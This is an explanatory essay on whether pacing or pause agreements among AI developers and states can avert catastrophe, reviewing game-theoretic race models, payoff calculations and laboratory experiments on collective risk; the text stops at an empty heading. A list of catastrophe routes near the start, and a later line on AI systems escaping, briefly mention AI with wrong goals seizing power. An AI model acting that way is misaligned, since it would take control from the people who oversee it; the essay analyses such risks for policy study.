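# Whether coordination among AI developers and governments can avert catastrophe, and how likely it is to succeed

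## What coordination on AI means and why it is hard

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, while the United States and China treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Many of the people who build the models believe that more capable ones could do enormous harm. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

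Coordination on AI means that two or more companies or states limit what they do with AI, by pledge, law or treaty, because the others do the same. The limit may be a pause, which halts the training or release of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. It may also be pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Neither has to end competition. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developers can agree not to undercut one another on safety and still compete over research.

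### What would count as a catastrophe

In this debate, "catastrophe" usually means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, but writers set very different thresholds for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Anthropic's chief executive uses the word more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His example of "catastrophic damage" is a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, which would be a historic disaster but far less severe than 100 million deaths. An agreement that prevents one of these kinds of event might do little to prevent the other.

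The route to disaster matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five:

- AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.
- A group that controls very capable AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A state attacks a rival to stop it from getting such AI first.
- One disruption after another wears institutions down until they collapse.
- People hand over power bit by bit to AI systems that each do as their users ask.

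Slowing down most obviously helps with the first risk, because it gives safety researchers more time. Preventive war grows out of the rivalry itself, so an agreement that both sides trusted could remove the motive for it without making any model safer. The gradual handover could happen whether AI development is slow or fast.

### Three levels of coordination

Companies can coordinate among themselves through pledges and common standards. This is the quickest route, but nothing forces them to comply. It can also conflict with competition law, which exists to stop rivals from making deals at the public's expense.

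One country can instead pass a law that binds every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would not sign a pledge. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argues for legislation because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. But a national law generally doesn't bind developers abroad, and Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries may compete to offer the lightest rules.

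Finally, states can bind each other by treaty or less formal understanding. The hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is an example, though it doesn't limit what either country can do. No higher authority enforces promises between states, so these agreements depend heavily on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

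Failure at one level tends to spread to the others. A company says it cannot slow down because its competitors will not, and then tells its government that regulation would let a foreign country take the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI, which opposed some proposed US rules, including rules on copyrighted material, because it said they would hurt the country in a race with China.

### Four separate questions

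The question "Will coordination work?" combines at least four questions: whether the parties will reach an agreement, whether they will keep it, whether keeping it will lower the risk of catastrophe, and by how much.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading US AI companies signed in September 2026, shows how much the first two can differ. The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they committed to hiring an outside auditor by 31 December and aimed to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. At the time of that meeting, the auditing that could show whether they were keeping the accord had not yet begun.

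An agreement can also achieve little even if everyone keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the danger as depending on how far the most capable AI has run ahead of what safety research and institutions can handle. On that assumption, existing models continue to pose a risk during a pause until safety catches up, and the pause helps only because safety work advances in the meantime. Amodei makes a similar point about the calls for a pause in 2023, which he thinks made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much. He now believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

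Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out a serious argument against slowing AI development. If researchers learn how to make AI safe mainly by studying the most capable models, or by using them to do the research, then slowing the development of those models also slows safety research. How far this is true is central to the whole subject, because someone who thinks safety work can be done with today's models will value a year's delay far more than someone who thinks it cannot.

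The expected benefit of coordination depends on how likely the parties are to reach an agreement, how likely they are to keep it, and how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 30% chance of reaching an agreement and a 50% chance of keeping it if they do, and that an agreement they keep cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points. The 50% is a conditional estimate because it assumes the parties have already reached an agreement. Someone who quotes it as "the chance that coordination succeeds" will sound more than three times as hopeful as someone who multiplies the first two figures and says 15%, even though they agree on every estimate.

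### Why restraint is hard

A company that gets ahead in AI keeps most of the gain, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. The gain is large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Being first can also bring scarce chips, data and staff, and customers who find it costly to switch. Askell and colleagues add that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay. Past that point, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, so liability law gives weak protection against the largest risks.

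Askell and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" that begins when one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, so the rivals cut their own spending to recover. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all been careful, but all of them are building riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early and mostly avoid this, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation and liability make them pay for unsafe products. They acknowledge that they treat companies as motivated only by profit, which they do not believe, and that they assume a real advantage in being first, which latecomers in other industries have often overcome.

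Coordination is harder when developers doubt that their rivals are showing the same restraint. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its pause in September weakened its competitive position. Such doubt is reasonable because companies can keep their best models private for some time. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between building a model and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a developer that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. States face the same problem, known as the security dilemma. One country arms itself for protection, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and all of them end up less safe.

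### Two games in one example

Game theorists have two standard models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too, and otherwise prefers to race. The same example can produce either game depending on the payoffs chosen. Those payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

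Two developers each choose to hold back or to race. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone, it has an 80% chance of getting 10 while the other gets nothing, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of them L. If both race, each has a 70% chance of getting 5, and with a 30% chance both lose L. One developer's average result is then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
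|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 5 | −0.2L |
| **Race** | 8 − 0.2L | 3.5 − 0.3L |

Against a rival that holds back, racing pays if 8 − 0.2L is more than 5, which is to say if L is below 15. Against a rival that races, racing pays if 3.5 − 0.3L is more than −0.2L, so if L is below 35. Three values of L show what follows:

| L | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
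|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | −5 | −4 | Do what the rival does |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | −8 | −8.5 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

If each developer's loss from a disaster is below 15, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a loss of 10, for example, both race and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. Explaining this to them doesn't help, because they already know it. Only different payoffs would help, such as a fine for racing. Between 15 and 35 they are in an assurance game, which has two equilibria (outcomes where neither side gains by changing its choice alone). Either both hold back or both race. Above 35, the fear of disaster is enough to make each developer hold back, even if the other races. Joining the race would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, and the added expected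 loss is more than the second racer can expect to win. Fudenberg and Koh find three similar zones in a much richer model where firms adjust their speed continuously.

In the middle zone, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. In the example, holding back is the better bet when the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds (35 − L) / (5 + L), which is about 90% at L = 16, 60% at L = 20, and 14% at L = 30. More participants make this threshold harder to reach. Suppose a developer with L = 20 faces five rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, and one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement. The chance that all five hold back is 59%, just below the 60% threshold, so the developer should race.

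Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, each with a counterpart in the example: high trust, a large shared gain from mutual restraint (the 5), little exposure for a party that holds back alone (the −0.2L), little advantage in racing alone (the 10) and a large shared loss when everyone races (the 0.3L). An agreement can change any of these conditions. For example, inspections raise trust, and sharing the benefits of AI with whoever is behind reduces exposure.

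L is the loss as each developer estimates it, and their estimates may differ. If one developer puts L at 25 and the other at 10, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, does better to race too. A single developer who is confident that the danger is small can therefore start a race even when most of the others would have preferred restraint. This is why evidence about how dangerous AI is may help coordination as much as inspections do.

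Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, presents races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Dasdan's preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), concludes that AI is structurally harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were. That conclusion depends on the premise that defection pays whatever others do, which in the example holds only while L is below 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once the payoffs are revised. They start with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. But on the revised payoffs, a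 party that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if the rival races. The game becomes an assurance game only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

The parties may not want mutual restraint at all, a less familiar situation that game theorists call a deadlock. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always cut corners earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, while two who are always careful earn 59 each. Mutual caution is better for them only when the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. People who think the danger from AI is small in effect believe that the real risk is below that threshold.

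### The main positions

Advocates of a full halt want states to agree a verifiable treaty banning the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, because they expect anything weaker to fail. Advocates of pacing want developers to slow down together and the law to hold them to it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of the largest AI companies joined this group in September 2026. Critics object to leaving the industry to police itself (e.g. Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Some sceptics think competition, profit and political resistance will defeat any slowdown. Others think a slowdown would be a mistake even if it held, because an authoritarian state might develop the most powerful AI first.

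## What game models of an AI race predict

The two-player example in the previous section gives each developer a single choice and invented payoffs. Since 2013, researchers have built fuller models in which players trade safety for speed, fall behind, catch up and respond to one another. Four of these models give conflicting predictions on the basic question of whether fear of a disaster that would hit everyone slows a race.

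### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

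A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a stronger one by skipping precautions.

In the first case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the gain is ε × se/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. If μ is at least en, teams don't cut safety at all. Otherwise they cut until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), and the chance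 of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero, but with five teams it is still 60%.

Information makes things worse. If each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's, it sets s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to s − Δ, which is then what winning is worth to it, whereas accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore be as careful as s = Δ/e before the runner-up finds overtaking worthwhile, and a leader with a thin margin can afford few precautions. For small μ, the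 overall risk is 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when teams know only their own capability and 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when they know everyone's. At μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
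| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

(The two figures for e = 0.5 in the last column come from a longer formula, which applies once μ exceeds e.)

More teams nearly always mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because a weak team that has cut corners on safety rarely wins against many rivals.

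Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. Their more pessimistic results depend on the assumptions that somebody always builds the AI and that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival. People who worry about extinction would reject the second assumption, and the later models don't include it.

### When disaster hits winner and loser alike

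A team in that model has at least one selfish reason for care, since it might have won without cutting corners. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, removes even that. Two states are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The leader pays a cost I. With probability p the AI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − p it is unsafe and costs each state D. More time for safety research raises p, but p is the same whichever state deploys. The payoffs are:

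- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The disaster term is identical in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)p], no matter how large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

If p = 0.8, I = 10, V = 30 and the winner takes everything (S = 0), then at D = 100 the leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower's is −20. At D = 1,000, the leader's is −186 and the follower's is −200. Leading is better by 14 in both cases, even though the leader expects a loss. With the same p, I and S, a state prefers leading to following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V exceeds 37.5 (for D = 100) or 262.5 (for D = 1,000). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

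The incentive to race is even stronger if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a state believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading has an extra advantage of 0.1 × D, which is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The states that fear disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each defended building advanced AI partly by arguing that others would do it less responsibly.

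Tan concludes that voluntary pauses will probably fail, and that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless the payoffs changed. One way to change them is to penalize only the leader. The penalty would have to be 2D to align the leader's incentives with the interests of both states, because the leader's gamble exposes both to the loss. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough collateral to cover global ruin and thinks the idea better suited to smaller disasters. The other way is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, promising the follower 40% of the prize is enough, and the required share approaches half as D grows.

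### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come close to the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. If the winning state raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, the chance is zero.

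Racing also improves a state's odds of winning. Between two equally capable states, with the settings Roussel and colleagues use for their first chart (W = 1 and an uncertainty parameter of 0.1), a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Two equal states that make the same choice win 50% of the time each. The payoffs to one state are then:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
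|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | 0.18 − 0.12C |
| **Race** | 0.69 − 0.12C | 0.43 − 0.15C |

When C is below about 1.6, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. They call this assurance game Trust. When C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

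The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it prefers to pause even if the other state races, because its lead is probably safe and racing would only add danger. The laggard then races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Some American critics of a pause fear this outcome, though in the model a higher C prevents it.

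Anything that makes winning less valuable lowers the thresholds. With W = 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 for equal states. More uncertainty also lowers them, and doubling the uncertainty parameter brings them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always builds it, so the parameter measures how much luck decides the winner, and racing does less to improve a state's chances when luck matters more.

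The result depends most on the definition of "pause". If both states pause, they still end up with superintelligence, one of them wins, and the risk is zero. This is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium that postpones the prize for everybody. If a pause delayed the benefits or left some danger in place, a state would choose it only at a higher C.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly perceive C as high. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, along with opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government's C is above or even near 1.6. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published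 a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

### Firms that can change speed at any moment

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing at full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms place no value on anything else a disaster would destroy, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they did.

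A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α > β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both slow to the speed of safety, a fraction g of racing speed, their profits grow at g(α − β), so joint restraint lowers profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's capability keeps growing at full speed.

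These two costs are also the thresholds in the main result. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing endlessly from the safety line as a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing equally unattractive. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing from the safety line is not. Between the two thresholds, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

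One of their numerical examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For two tied firms on the safety line, pacing for ever is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing for ever is worth about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival goes on racing, the firm gets 0.340. That is slightly less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing from the start, and the difference is enough to keep the race going.

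In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms' behavior depends on their position relative to the safety line. Below it they race, since there is no danger yet. On the line they advance at the same speed as safety. A moderate distance above it, they pause until safety catches up. Beyond a certain distance they race again, because the wait would be long and costly, and existing models would remain dangerous throughout. Firms that delay an agreement too long may therefore no longer want one.

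If one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, and a leader that chooses restraint lets it catch up. A government whose priority is to protect its country's lead won't like this way of reaching a stable slowdown.

Faster safety research (a higher g) reduces both what a firm gives up by keeping to the safety line and the danger of racing. The firm gives up less because the line moves almost as fast as the firm can, and racing is less dangerous because a racing firm moves above the line more slowly. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the line, the two shrink together and neither clearly outweighs the other, so faster safety research doesn't necessarily make racing pointless.

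Let κ be the increase in hazard per unit of distance. With the same α, β and discount rate as before, the thresholds for κ approach 2 and 4 as g approaches 1. At κ = 3, racing therefore remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances, as long as it stays below the firms' top speed. In the numerical example, κ is about 6.4, and fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium. The result also depends on how the hazard changes with distance. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as firms cross the line and stays there, racing gets no safer as g rises, and fast enough progress ends the racing equilibrium.

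### Conditional strategies and repeated play

Players who interact repeatedly can make their restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint. The harshest such strategy is the "grim trigger", under which a firm paces as long as its rival does and races forever after any departure from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper threshold, this strategy sustains permanent pacing from a tie on the safety line if and only if both firms always prefer joint pacing to joint racing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so once one firm races, the other does best by racing too.

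When the effective hazard is below the lower threshold and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts from a tie on the safety line is a perpetual race, whatever promises or threats of punishment the firms make.

Conditional restraint also requires firms to detect cheating soon enough. With the same values as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, the pacing arrangement holds if a firm's hidden progress is discovered within about 0.61 time units in the model. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Firms that are less afraid of disaster therefore need to detect cheating about seven times faster.

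Dasdan doubts that repetition helps with AI. The standard theorems on repeated games require patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and Dasdan argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. The objection about endless repetition seems the most serious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race never ends and firms earn profits indefinitely. But if the first developer to reach some level of capability could dominate its rivals permanently, as Tan assumes, they would have no later round in which to punish it. A threat to resume racing would then stop working in the last stretch of the race, when the temptation to defect is greatest.

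### Why the models disagree

One possible explanation is that an additional racer adds more to the shared risk in some models than in others. A state has a strong reason to stay out if its entry would greatly increase the danger, but little reason if it believes a rival will cause the same danger anyway.

This doesn't explain the sharpest disagreement. In Tan's model, a state that deploys before its rival adds no risk, since p is the same for both. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a second firm that keeps level with the first also adds none, because the risk depends only on the most capable AI. Yet Tan finds that disaster has no deterrent effect, while Fudenberg and Koh find that enough risk makes mutual restraint stable.

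The two models differ in what happens when a player holds back. Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that the rival will deploy, and says so openly, calling the opponent's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The model leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. Suppose it is worth 0 to each. Deploying has a negative expected value anywhere in the suicide region (−6 in the example), so a state confident that its rival would wait would do better to wait too. A larger D would strengthen that preference. The disaster term cancels only for a state that assumes its rival will deploy.

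*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the comparison that Tan leaves out. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, the result is doom with some probability and victory for that side otherwise. If doom is k times as bad as victory is good, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 10% for k = 9 and 1% for k = 99. Above this threshold, the race is an assurance game. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side that builds alone or joins in mutual restraint doesn't lose.

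Tan's pessimism is still partly justified. If both states expect the prize to keep growing until deployment is worthwhile in its own right, each will want to move just before the other, which can push both to move earlier and earlier. They would need a binding commitment or a shared prize to prevent this. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the different result to timing, because the players in that model choose before the race has begun. If that is right, coordination is much easier to start early than late.

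Whether mutual restraint can last depends on how much danger the first racer creates by breaking it. The danger added by the next racer matters once the race is under way, because whether anyone would then hold back alone depends on it. In Roussel and colleagues' model with equal states, the first racer creates a 12.3% risk of catastrophe and the second raises it only to 15%, because only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. This difference in added risk is why the two thresholds, 1.6 and 8.9, are so far apart.

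If that one assumption changes, so that each racing state has its own 15% chance of causing the catastrophe whether or not it wins, a second racer raises the risk from 15% to almost 28%. The threshold for pausing falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 against a pausing rival, and from 8.9 to about 1.6 against a racing one. The range in which states need to trust each other nearly disappears, because almost any state frightened enough to join a pause would also pause alone. The discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point in general terms.

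So it matters a great deal whether a second AI project is a second source of danger. A developer that expects the first superintelligence to take control of events, for good or ill, will think its own entry into the race adds little danger, while one that worries about many systems failing or escaping separately should think it adds a lot. None of the four models settles which developer is right.

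The models' findings on transparency also seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival's hidden progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In the first model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to skimp on safety. In the second, firms can respond to what they see, so the prospect of discovery deters cheating. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would calm a race while both states were far from deployment, but that a state might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence if it learned its rival was about to finish.

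### Assumptions the models share

Three of the four models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that few states have the computing power and talent to compete. The assumption is harder to defend for companies, and results are mostly worse in models with more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Past a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes help, as Armstrong and colleagues also suggested. Mergers reduce the number of racers but concentrate power over AI, a danger that none of these models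 includes.

If the risk depends only on the most capable AI, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, an extra competitor far behind the leaders adds no danger until it catches up.

The assumption that everyone agrees about the risk is probably the most misleading of the three. Different estimates of the loss can start a race, as the previous section showed, and so can different estimates of its probability. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable states might both put C at 10. One believes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it pauses whatever its rival does. The other believes the risk is 1% but expects the same gain in speed. It would pause only if C were at least 38, so it races. Roussel and colleagues' equations rule this case out because they tie speed to risk, so a state that takes only a 1% risk gains very little speed. But many advocates of racing believe in practice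 that they can be both fast and fairly safe.

Finally, the models that deal with states treat each one as a single decision-maker with stable aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out domestic politics, such as the American presidential election every four years, which rewards short-term decisions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such impatience makes pacing harder to sustain. Raising the discount rate in the earlier calculation from 3 to 5 doubles the limiting thresholds for κ, from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8, so players can no longer sustain pacing at κ = 3. Leaders may also have personal stakes that their countries do not share. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that for someone already in power, building superintelligence quickly could determine whether they die of old age or live more or less indefinitely.

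## What experiments and war games show about groups facing a shared disaster

Players in a game model never misread a rival or lose patience, so researchers have studied how real people handle small versions of the problem, playing for real money or acting out roles in an invented crisis. Most of the laboratory work comes from research on climate change, where countries also have to share the cost of avoiding a common disaster.

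### Paying together to avoid a probable loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, formed groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, half of the group's money, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

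A player who pays a fair share gives up €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player ends up with an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. So the group does better by accepting the risk at 10% and has nothing to gain from paying at 50%. Reaching the target is clearly worthwhile only at 90%, but only about half of the groups facing that risk reached it. Groups facing lower risks reached it less often.

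The failures at 10% risk are therefore examples of the deadlock described in the first section, in which the parties don't want mutual restraint, and not failures of coordination. In this game, reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if the risk is larger than the share of their money that players have to give up. By the same reasoning, a 15% risk of losing everything would justify giving up at most 15% of it. People who disagree about slowing AI may disagree as much about how much it would sacrifice as about the risk. The half of the groups that failed at 90% risk are more worrying, because their members would have ended up with at least five times as much money, on average, if they had all paid their share.

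*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar game in which players did better, even in culturally mixed groups, when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders, but it helped the more generous players keep paying when their group had fallen behind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that inequality complicated matters when the 90% game was repeated with starting sums from €20 to €60.

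### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In that game, everyone knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

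Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips and stood to lose €15 each. Others knew the threshold, but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Others knew the loss, but only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. The remaining groups knew neither figure exactly. The average possible threshold and the average possible loss were the same for all groups.

| What the students didn't know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought by a group | Average pledge per student | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
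|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 8 of 10 | 151 | 14.7 | 98% |
| **How bad the loss would be** | 10 of 10 | 156 | 14.4 | 98% |
| **Where the threshold was** | 0 of 10 | 77 | 15.8 | 18% |
| **Both** | 0 of 10 | 80 | 15.5 | 25% |

Cooperation held up when groups were uncertain about the size of the loss, but collapsed when they didn't know the threshold for avoiding it. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%.

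The reason is that a single chip can decide whether everyone suffers the loss. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the students reach it exactly by buying 15 each. A student who buys one fewer saves €1 but makes everyone, including themselves, lose €15. Nobody wants to do that, and everyone knows that nobody wants to. The same is true if the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, because it still averages €15.

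If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Every chip also pays each student €0.05, so an expensive chip, which costs its buyer €1, is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the ten students together. The group should therefore buy all 200 chips. But a student who skips the ten expensive chips while the others buy theirs saves €10 and loses only €2 on average. The threat of disaster no longer deters free riding, and the game changes from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma.

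More than a third of the students who faced an uncertain threshold bought their ten cheap chips and no others. This may have felt like a reasonable contribution, but if all ten members of a group had done it, the group would have had 100 chips, and disaster would still have been certain.

### How much uncertainty is too much

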